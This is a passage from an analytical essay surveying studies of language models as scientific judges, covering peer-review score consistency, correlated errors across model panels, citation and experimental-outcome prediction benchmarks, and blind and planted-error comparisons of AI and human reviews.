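Authors can exploit such preferences. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores model reviewers give it. If many authors do this, the scores will become less accurate, as in the earlier example of quality and persuasiveness.

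### Asking the same model again

Some of a model's error varies randomly from one run to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

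Voss seems too harsh in calling even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper a basic failure in a reviewer, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally uncertain, identical scores across ten runs for 56.5% of papers would mean that any two runs agreed about 90% of the time. The scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of the papers. Two human reviewers differ far more, although the fairest comparison would be one person reviewing the same paper twice without remembering it. Some models are less consistent. *Style over Substance?* tested repeated scoring on only ten papers and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

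Random error is easy to reduce by averaging several runs. When Huang and Zhou did this with GPT-4o-mini, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 with one run to 0.46 with two, but a third run added nothing. The model repeats the remaining error in every run, so removing it requires a judge that makes different errors.

### Eight models and three human reviewers

Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether a mixed panel of models provides this variety. They gave 1,404 submissions from six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025 to a panel of up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. They compared the models with the human record at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' replies, the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's decision.

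Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, so by this standard a single model is about as good as a typical expert. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed most closely. Some of the agreement could come from memorized reviews, since ICLR had published its reviews from these years before developers trained the newest models.

Together, the models were worth much less than eight people. Their pooled scores agreed with human ratings only as well as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the errors of human reviewers. A textbook formula connects these two results. Suppose each score is the paper's quality plus an error, all errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

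σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m scores with independent errors has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight judges whose errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) count as eight, and eight judges who always make the same errors (ρ = 1) count as one. For eight models to be worth 3.0 reviewers, ρ must be 0.24, and for them to be worth 2.4 it must be 0.33. With those values, the formula also predicts what panels of other sizes would be worth:

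| Models on the panel | Human reviewers it is worth if ρ = 0.24 | Human reviewers it is worth if ρ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Doubling the panel from eight models to 16 adds the equivalent of half a reviewer at most. The last two rows assume that the additional models are as accurate as the first eight and no more similar to one another.

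The formula treats human reviewers' errors as independent, but they are partly correlated. If that correlation is h, the ρ in the formula is the excess correlation between models, (true ρ − h)/(1 − h). Given the finding that models' errors are two to four times as correlated as humans', this implies a true correlation between models of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The numbers in the table stay the same.

The average score from eight models is nearly as informative as the average from the usual three or four human reviewers, and it costs a tiny fraction as much. With the reviewer noise that Bao and colleagues measured, one human reviewer picks the better of two papers about 70% of the time. The eight models are equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 reviewers, whose average picks the better paper 77% to 78% of the time. The average of eight reviewers with independent errors picks it 85% of the time. The eight models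 are therefore clearly better than one reviewer, but anyone who counts them as eight separate opinions will be far too confident in the result.

Better models may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public test collections and a job-applicant screening task. On one collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same errors, and so did larger, more accurate models from different companies. A panel of the eight best models may therefore be less varied than one would expect from their different makers.

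The models' written criticism also had gaps, with all eight reviews together missing 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that this does not mean the reviews were that incomplete, because the measure gives no credit for concerns that only the models raised. It also notes that automated assessments, which the researchers checked against human annotations, decided what counted as missed. People who review the same paper also notice different things, so a second human panel would miss some of the first panel's points too. Still, if the models' gaps were independent, eight reviews would together miss only about 6% of the human points, even if each missed 70%.

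At a conference, discussion is supposed to correct such omissions. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation suggested that human discussion may have a similar effect.

Nine models then took the area chair's role. They unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when working from model reviews, and on 5.8% when working from the human reviews. Newsroom America describes one rejected paper that all nine accepted after reading the model reviews, although most of them rejected it after reading the human ones. The comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference based its decision on them. But it also illustrates that a unanimous vote is weak evidence when all the voters have read the same reviews.

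Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None both made the models' judgments independent again and improved the panel's scores.

### What models and people criticise

The types of criticism also differ. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in the reviews they studied into 14 themes. Models and people both often complained about narrow experiments, for example, but models more often asked for comparisons with existing methods, and people more often asked about computing costs.

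Human and model reviewers also tend to criticize different parts of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compared human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024 with model reviews from ICLR 2027. Human reviewers drew more of their criticisms from the first five pages and almost none from beyond page 30. Model criticisms were most frequent well into the appendix and continued past page 30. A likely reason is that a model can read another 20 pages very quickly, while a human reviewer runs out of time. The models' attention to the appendix could help in checking soundness, because appendices often contain proofs and experimental details. It is less likely to help in judging importance, which authors usually argue for at the beginning.

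The same study found that the share of criticisms about the appendix rose sharply in the ICLR 2026 reviews. One explanation is that some reviewers were using models. Voss cites an earlier estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the conference's 76,139 reviews. Several of the comparisons above use ICLR 2026 as their human standard, so part of the agreement they measured may be between models.

### Novelty, importance and soundness

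Most of these studies compare only overall ratings. On ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a paper can score 1 for well-known results or 2 for technical flaws, and it needs high impact in at least one area to score 5. A model and a human reviewer may therefore agree on a low score even though one thinks the paper is wrong and the other thinks it is unoriginal. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem with a benchmark that rates model reviewers on several dimensions.

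The clearest separate evidence concerns soundness. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), three Claude models reviewed 60 papers in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Deleting all the experiments and tables lowered the score by about 6 points with Opus, the largest model, and not at all with Haiku, the smallest. The text of a review can therefore contain evidence that a paper is unsound while the score hardly reflects it, and anyone who chooses papers by score alone will miss that evidence.

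The distinction between oral papers and posters comes closest to a separate test of importance. The models failed to tell the two apart, but human committees are so inconsistent there that the result proves little. Novelty is even harder to isolate. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez turned off web search so that the models could not look up the decisions, but this also kept the models from searching the literature. Their judgments of novelty therefore depended on their training data, and they could have missed any recent paper that had already presented the same idea.

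### What agreement cannot show

A model can match reviewers closely by sharing their mistakes. Suppose three reviewers overlook a faulty step in a proof and recommend the paper. A model that finds the fault and gives the paper a low score then counts as less accurate than one that also overlooks it.

Agreement with human scores can also hide mistakes that only the model makes. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human scores more closely than any other model, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording. It favoured the confident version of a paper seven times as often as the cautious one. This preference did not show in the agreement figure because the researchers computed it on the original papers, which vary much less in how cautiously they are written.

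Even a model that reproduced reviewers' scores perfectly would share their limited ability to recognise research that will matter. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations for the roughly 400 papers they could trace among those accepted at NeurIPS 2014. Among rejected papers, those with low scores had less impact on average, so the reviewers were better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work.

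For this reason, Clanuwat (2026) argues in *Beyond Imitation* that researchers should stop treating imitation of human reviews as the main goal. Clanuwat instead proposes inserting logical contradictions into papers and counting how many a judge finds, because the right answer is then known without relying on reviewers' opinions.

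## Predicting which research will succeed

Researchers can rely less on reviewers' opinions by testing a model's judgments against later events. They show the model an idea, abstract or proposal without its results and ask, for example, which of two papers attracted more citations or which of two methods worked better. A good score is weak evidence of good judgment if the model learned the outcome in training, or if the outcome has little to do with quality. The score is also hard to interpret unless people have tried the same task, and some studies tested only models.

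### Predicting citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind, SciJudgeBench, from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the more cited one as better. This gave 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them in physics. In the 1,000 main test pairs, which contain none of the training papers, the more cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

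Tong and colleagues then trained open models to predict the winner, and called the result Scientific Judge. For each pair, the model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, and writes eight separate chains of reasoning that each end in a choice. Training makes the chains that reached the right choice more likely. They test the judge on each pair in both orders, and count the pair as correct only if it picks the right paper both times. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero.

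The best version, with 30 billion parameters, got 82.7% of the test pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 got 81.6% with no special training. There is no human score for comparison. Accuracy would be lower on ordinary pairs, because every test pair has a clear winner. For example, if paper quality and a judge's scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, the judge picks the better of two random papers 67% of the time, but 79% of the time when the papers are two standard deviations apart in quality.

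Many of the papers were public before developers trained these models, so the training data might have shown which ones became famous. To check this, Tong and colleagues used 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the 30-billion-parameter model they started from. Their training raised the model's accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, almost the same gain as on the main test. They report no such check for GPT-5.4.

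Models did poorly on *TastyBench*, a much smaller and harder test. It contains 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement-learning methods that improve models' mathematics, coding and reasoning. The label is citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gained citations over its first 15 months. The judge reads a one-paragraph description of each method and compares the papers two at a time. Its score is the correlation between the resulting ranking and the ranking by citation velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, were about equally bad, even when the prompt asked directly about citations. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of about 68%, only when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

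Leakage cannot explain these poor results, because knowing the papers would only have helped. But with 38 papers, a judge with no skill could easily get a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. *TastyBench* has no human baseline either. All the papers came from one narrow area and had at least 20 citations, so a judge gained nothing by spotting hopeless papers or popular fields.

### Whether citations measure importance or popularity

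A mediocre paper can get many citations because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable, and an important one can go unnoticed for years. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, add that citations depend partly on the journal's prestige and are not yet available when reviewers decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

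Tong and colleagues tested the simplest versions of this objection. They collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, and 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs too, so the judge had learned more than which researchers are prominent and which topics are fashionable.

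Training on citations also helped the judge predict other labels. On pairs of ICLR submissions, its agreement with reviewers' ratings rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. On pairs labelled by Altmetric scores, which measure attention in news and social media, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. The ICLR result suggests that the judge detects something experts value, and the Altmetric result suggests that it also detects what attracts attention. The ICLR pairs were easy, since they came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings and typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. Ratings and citations may match at the extremes but still differ for most good papers, as Cortes and Lawrence's NeurIPS data also suggest.

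Mixing citations with other indicators doesn't remove the problem. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score papers on seven dimensions, giving 29.5% of the weight to citations, 15.3% to the journal's prestige and 10.1% to the number of authors and countries involved. They derived the weights from how well each dimension predicts citations and journal prestige, so popularity influences the whole index. These two measures of success are also far from interchangeable, since citations and the other five dimensions together explained only 17% of the variation in journal prestige.

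Citations may become a worse standard as models help write more papers. In an experiment in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a fixed set of real papers. Models from different companies favoured the same papers, and the titles and abstracts were enough to predict which ones. Domain experts who chose from the same sets showed no detectable preference of this kind. If authors let models pick their references, citation counts will increasingly reflect which papers models tend to choose, and a model judge will seem to predict importance when it is predicting other models' choices.

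The objection is therefore partly right. A judge that predicts citations well can identify which papers other researchers will take up. Being taken up overlaps with being important, but it leaves out work that is ahead of its time or matters greatly to a small field.

### Predicting experimental results

An experiment's outcome is less a matter of opinion than its significance. BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), was an early test of whether models can predict outcomes. Each item pairs a neuroscience abstract with a copy whose findings have been altered, and the task is to pick the original. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that a model picks the version to which it assigns the higher probability. Models beat neuroscientists at this, and a model tuned on neuroscience papers did better still. The abstracts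 were recent, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data.

BrainBench is easier than real prediction because the judge is shown the true result and only has to tell it from a false one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, point out that even a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, gets more than 80% right. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on text written backwards also do very well. Those models may have learned which findings go together, but the result shows that a model can pass the test without reading the way a person does.

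Wen and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training, and had a model describe each one without its results. The correct answer was the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The paper's authors chose those benchmarks, and authors tend to publish methods that win, so a judge might score well by always picking the newer method. But the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system hardly depended on which method was newer.

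Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a tool for finding related papers. To prevent leakage, they tested the system only on pairs with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search to papers from before that date. On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds also judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Wen and colleagues used the same answers to identify the best researcher on each topic, and these researchers were right 60.0% of the time.

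The system got 29 pairs right and the experts' majority vote got 22. A gap of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is better than experts. The results are stronger evidence that the task is hard for people. On average, the researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas that had never been online. These came from a study by Si and colleagues in which researchers carried out ideas written by people and by a model. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. The result can't be due to leakage, but it is weak evidence of skill, since random guessing would do at least as well 8% of the time.

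Accuracy is much lower when the task isn't a choice between two options. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 expert-written questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a number or a written prediction. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

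The experts could tell which outcomes they could predict much better than the models could. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered unanswerable without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated an outcome and however confident they said they were. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were right more often when they were more confident. This may be because BrainBench measures confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to the text, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models to state it. For a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip, an expert with 20% accuracy who knows which predictions to trust is more useful than a model with 26% accuracy whose stated confidence does not indicate when it is right.

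### Judging soundness from a proposal

A reviewer of proposals also has to notice when an experiment could not test its hypothesis. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test this, starting from 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026. They kept only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness. They labelled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as strong and those with 2 or less as weak, and dropped the rest.

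Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper back into a proposal, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments in nearly the original words and leaving out the results. Other models split each proposal into claims and checked whether the paper supported them. Ho and colleagues discarded proposals with less than 70% of their claims supported, which left 641 strong and 458 weak ones.

Twelve models judged the proposals, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject anything not clearly rigorous. Because the label comes from reviewers who had read the results, Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals, one researcher per proposal, with the same information as the models. The published scores are enough to work out how often these researchers matched the ICLR labels:

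| Judge | Weak proposals rejected | Strong proposals approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 1,099 proposals** | | | |
| Average model, standard prompt | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| Rule based only on length | 58.5% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| **The 327 that researchers judged** | | | |
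| Average model, standard prompt | 34.7% | 83.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 54.4% | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Researchers | 91.8% | 58.0% | 74.9% |

A judge that guesses or gives every proposal the same verdict would score 50% in the last column. With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. With the strict prompt, they tended to reject strong proposals instead, and were no better at telling weak from strong. GPT-5.4, the best model under the standard prompt, rejected everything under the strict one. The average model did slightly worse than a rule based only on proposal length, although Ho and colleagues used the labels to set that rule's cutoff.

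The researchers were better than any of the models at telling weak proposals from strong ones, and they erred towards rejection. The models were about as lenient when measured against the researchers' verdicts as against the ICLR labels, approving 65% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound. The models' errors therefore do not come only from judging proposals by labels that depend on later results.

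Leakage of the reviews into training data is also an unlikely explanation. A model that had memorized the reviews should have rejected more of the weak proposals. When their training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submissions, models approved 77% of that year's weak proposals, about the same share as for all years together.

Models can detect some flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 strong proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. With subtler flaws, a model may identify the problem but still approve the proposal. One weak proposal was for a more efficient way to process speech but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 identified this omission and still rated the proposal as sound. The same gap between comments and score appeared in *PaperAnchor*.

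### What specialised training adds

For citations, training brings a small open model up to the level of a large general one. For experimental results and journal prestige, trained models are well ahead of the general models in these studies:

| What the judge predicts | General model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| More-cited paper (Tong and colleagues) | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% |
| Better-performing method (Wen and colleagues) | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% |
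| Better-performing method on one benchmark (Mule and colleagues) | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Journal tier, out of four (Gong and colleagues) | 31.1% (average of 11 models) | 59.2% |

The third row comes from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. Their main test pairs come from the same years as the training pairs, so the models may have already seen some of the results.

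In the last row, Gong and colleagues had judges read short research pitches from management articles published after June 2025 and guess the prestige of the journal, where chance accuracy was 25%. Their trained model, which has only 4 billion parameters, did better than a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches. However, each pitch had only about three ratings from the panel, and the model may have learned which questions each journal tends to publish rather than which are good.

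Some of the gains from training come from correcting a simple fault. One of Tong and colleagues' smallest models scored 5.3% before training, probably because it mostly chose by position or failed to give a usable answer. Guessing would score about 25%, because a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders. After training, the model scored 61.9%. Wen and colleagues had the same requirement, so they are too harsh in describing scores like GPT-4.1's 51.9% as no better than guessing.

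Training also transfers only partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model on computer science alone, its accuracy in other fields rose by 3 to 7 points, compared with 10 to 17 points when the training covered those fields. On biology preprints, which neither version had trained on, the broader training added only 6 points.

Several of the most accurate judges give no reasons. Wen and colleagues' system scored 77.0% when trained to answer directly and 48.0% when trained on reasoning written by GPT-4.1. Mule and colleagues' model lost about six points when it had to explain its choice, and Gong and colleagues also got better results from direct answers. These judges can be used to filter proposals, but their output doesn't show researchers what to fix.

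Tong and colleagues also used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a generator, rewarding it for ideas that the judge preferred. Three general models then voted on which ideas would get more citations, and chose the trained generator's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. When a judge without citation training supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the only evidence that they were better is the votes of other models.

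## Blind comparisons of written reviews, and tests with planted errors

Researchers test models' written criticism, as distinct from their scores and predictions, in two main ways. In one, judges compare two reviews of the same paper without knowing who wrote them. In the other, researchers insert an error into a paper and check whether the review mentions it. In 2026, models beat human reviewers by wide margins in prominent tests of both kinds. Their results are more mixed when the papers' authors or specialists judge the reviews. Older models also did much worse on real errors than on planted ones.

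### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared a model with human reviewers working under good conditions. The reviewers came from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, where King and Worthington both work, developed the service. Reviewers read the whole anonymised draft, write at least one and a half to two pages, and try to help the author improve it. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high, and former journal editors called the reviews among the best they had seen.

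The study covers all 124 eligible drafts from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two human reviews, which makes 134 human reviews in total. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a specially written prompt and web search, which it used 12.4 times per review on average.

GPT-5.5 judged the reviews in pairs. It first decided which of seven areas, such as methods or figures, applied to the draft. It then compared the two reviews overall and in each area, and rated each review from 0 to 10. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

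The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and in the other two GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins. *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), gives more detail on an earlier version of the paper. The AI reviews averaged 8.7 and the human ones 6.0. The AI reviews won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication.

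Much of Claude's lead on sources came from web search. Without it, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. The human reviews averaged just 2.95 on figures and tables, partly because many didn't mention the figures.

Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each. They had not read the drafts, and they did not know that a model had written one review in each pair. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. 新浪网 adds that the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time, and that one of them chose the AI review every time. If all three saw the same ten pairs, these figures imply that all three preferred the AI review in seven pairs, two did in another two, and one did in the last. The AI review therefore won a majority in nine of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

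GPT-5.5 chose the AI review practically every time, and the editors chose it 26 out of 30 times, so they agreed 87% of the time. 新浪网 finds it striking that the editors agreed with one another less often than that, but a judge that always chose the AI review without reading anything would have agreed with the editors as often as GPT-5.5 did.

### False statements about the drafts

Because a review can be impressive and still get the paper wrong, King and Worthington split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into single claims, hid who had made them, and had a model check each claim against the draft. A claim counted as wrong only if the draft contained evidence against it. For example, a claim that the paper has no robustness checks would be wrong if Section 5 described some.

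| | Human reviews | AI reviews without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 956 | 1,039 |
| Wrong claims | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The average human review thus contained about 1.1 false statements about the draft, and the average AI review about 0.4. The checking model seems reliable. People who rechecked 90 of its verdicts agreed with 87, and it had wrongly faulted Claude in the other three. It also caught all 258 claims that the researchers had reversed by changing a few words. The researchers separately checked 651 references in the tuned reviews and found none that were fabricated.

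These error rates cover only what reviewers wrote, so they don't include serious flaws that a reviewer overlooked. A claim that can't be checked against the draft, such as that the research question is unimportant, is never counted as wrong.

### Whether AI judges favour AI reviews

GPT-5.5 may give higher scores to text just because another model wrote it. Earlier research found such a bias, and using a judge from a different company doesn't necessarily remove it. King and Worthington tested this and several other explanations for the AI reviews' lead. The table draws on 新浪网 and, for the check with the full draft, on Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

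| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reviews win | Use only the 44 pairs of similar length | AI reviews won all 44 |
| The judge likes AI style | Have Claude rewrite the human reviews in AI style, keeping their points | Human reviews won none, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| The judge had not seen the drafts | Give GPT-5.5 the full draft | AI reviews won at least 132 of 134 |
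| Claude remembers the published papers | Compare ratings of its reviews of old and new drafts, without web search | 8.2 for drafts up to 2022, 8.1 for drafts from 2025–2026 |
| The result depends on one judge | Let Claude and GPT each review and judge, in 416 comparisons | AI reviews won over 90% with either judge |

The rewriting test gives the best evidence about style. If GPT-5.5 had favored AI phrasing, the human reviews should have done better after the rewrite, but they did slightly worse. The editors' choices also suggest that style explains little of the gap.

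The checks are less able to rule out that Claude and GPT-5.5 judge the importance of points in the same way. Heng Li (2026) raises this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, citing work by Baumann and colleagues on how alike models think. If both models tend to overlook a certain kind of statistical bias, GPT-5.5 will give a human reviewer little credit for pointing it out, even with the draft at hand, and won't mark Claude down for omitting it. This worry is realistic, since the eight models in the conference study together missed at least a third of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

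Comparing reviews area by area also rewards completeness. This is fair insofar as rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, but a reviewer who spends two pages on one fatal flaw in the method will lose on figures, sources and framing. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports a complaint that a model made up these areas, whereas Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own. Erz also reports critics' concerns that nearly all the drafts were quantitative and that the editors may not have been specialists in the drafts' topics. Editors who neither know the topic nor have read the draft can tell whether a criticism is clear and specific, but often cannot tell whether it is right or important.

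King and Worthington's experiment is strong evidence that the AI reviews covered more ground and misdescribed the drafts less often. The experiment did not measure whether authors wrote better papers after reading the AI reviews, and one unexpected insight might help an author more than ten accurate comments.

### When journals, authors and specialists compare reviews

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, which had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors didn't know which reviews came from models, and they rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

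The two results are compatible, because a review that makes a few points clearly can get high ratings and still cover less than a human review. But the *BMJ Open* result conflicts with the idea that models are always more thorough. Thoroughness probably depends a great deal on the model and its instructions. King and Worthington ran Claude at its highest reasoning setting and asked it to be comprehensive.

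Authors are in some ways better judges of reviews than editors, because they know the paper thoroughly. In a study by Lemberger and colleagues, cited by Li, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li's conclusion that authors and reviewers generally judge AI reviews to be worse is too strong, since authors in a much larger trial at the AAAI-26 conference preferred the AI review on most criteria. Authors may also favour whichever review asks them to do less work, as Li acknowledges.

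Carnegie Mellon's CMU Paper Reviewer project had expert scientists assess each criticism in human and AI reviews. Judged on whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the paper's top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This result is stronger than the percentage suggests, because if a paper has three human reviewers, a fourth of equal ability would rank first only about a quarter of the time. It is still far less one-sided than 132 wins out of 134, although the reviewing model was also older.

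### Planted errors

Clanuwat and four colleagues argue for testing reviewers on planted contradictions, and they built a large test of this kind from 257 papers presented at five AI conferences in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers wanted to distinguish errors that undermine a paper from errors in minor details, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map each paper as a network of claims, evidence, methods and implementation details. A main claim has distance 0, something directly linked to it has distance 1, and so on. For each distance, they made a new version of the paper with one passage replaced by a contradiction, which gave 1,164 altered versions in total. OpenAI's o3 then compared each review with the original and altered passages to judge whether the reviewer had found the contradiction.

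The best system used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and had it read the paper three times before writing the review. Each system wrote several reviews of each paper, usually four, and passed if any of them mentioned the error. The best system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as any of the three older systems. Part of this lead came from the model, since switching one older system from GPT to Claude Sonnet 4 raised its detection rate considerably. All the systems found a smaller share of the errors planted further from the main claims.

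The true detection rates may be somewhat higher. Among the checked cases where the three-pass system had found the error, o3 recognised 86.8%. If that rate applies generally and o3 gives almost no false credit, a measured rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 81%.

Newer models have done much better at finding planted errors in clinical trial papers. In 2008, 607 human reviewers found about 27% of the methodological errors planted in medical papers. In a 2026 study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, 15 models reviewed the same papers. The Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (Geekweek) gives detection rates from 53% for the weakest model to 96% for Claude Opus 5.5.

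Because the models might have memorised the old papers, the researchers also planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026. Opus 5.5 found 99% of these errors, according to a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1 (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Two other Claude models graded the reviews using a fixed list of the errors, which left little room for bias towards a model from the same family.

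Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the high scores. The comparison with people is less certain, because the human reviewers of 2008 didn't know that the papers contained planted errors, and reviewers today might do better. Li accepts that models are good at spotting errors but argues that such tests have little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. A reviewer can find many common errors in trials, such as biased allocation of patients or missing ethical approval, by working through a checklist, but no checklist covers the flaws peculiar to a new method.

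### Real errors and false alarms

Planted errors may also be easier to find because they don't fit the surrounding text. Clanuwat and colleagues had people read 50 of the contradictions they had planted. The readers judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

The researchers then ran the same systems on papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, and compared the reviews with the authors' explanations for the withdrawals. A review met the strict standard if it named the same error as the author, and the looser one if it raised a similar concern.

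| System | Same error | Similar concern |
|---|---|---|
| Three-pass system with Claude | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

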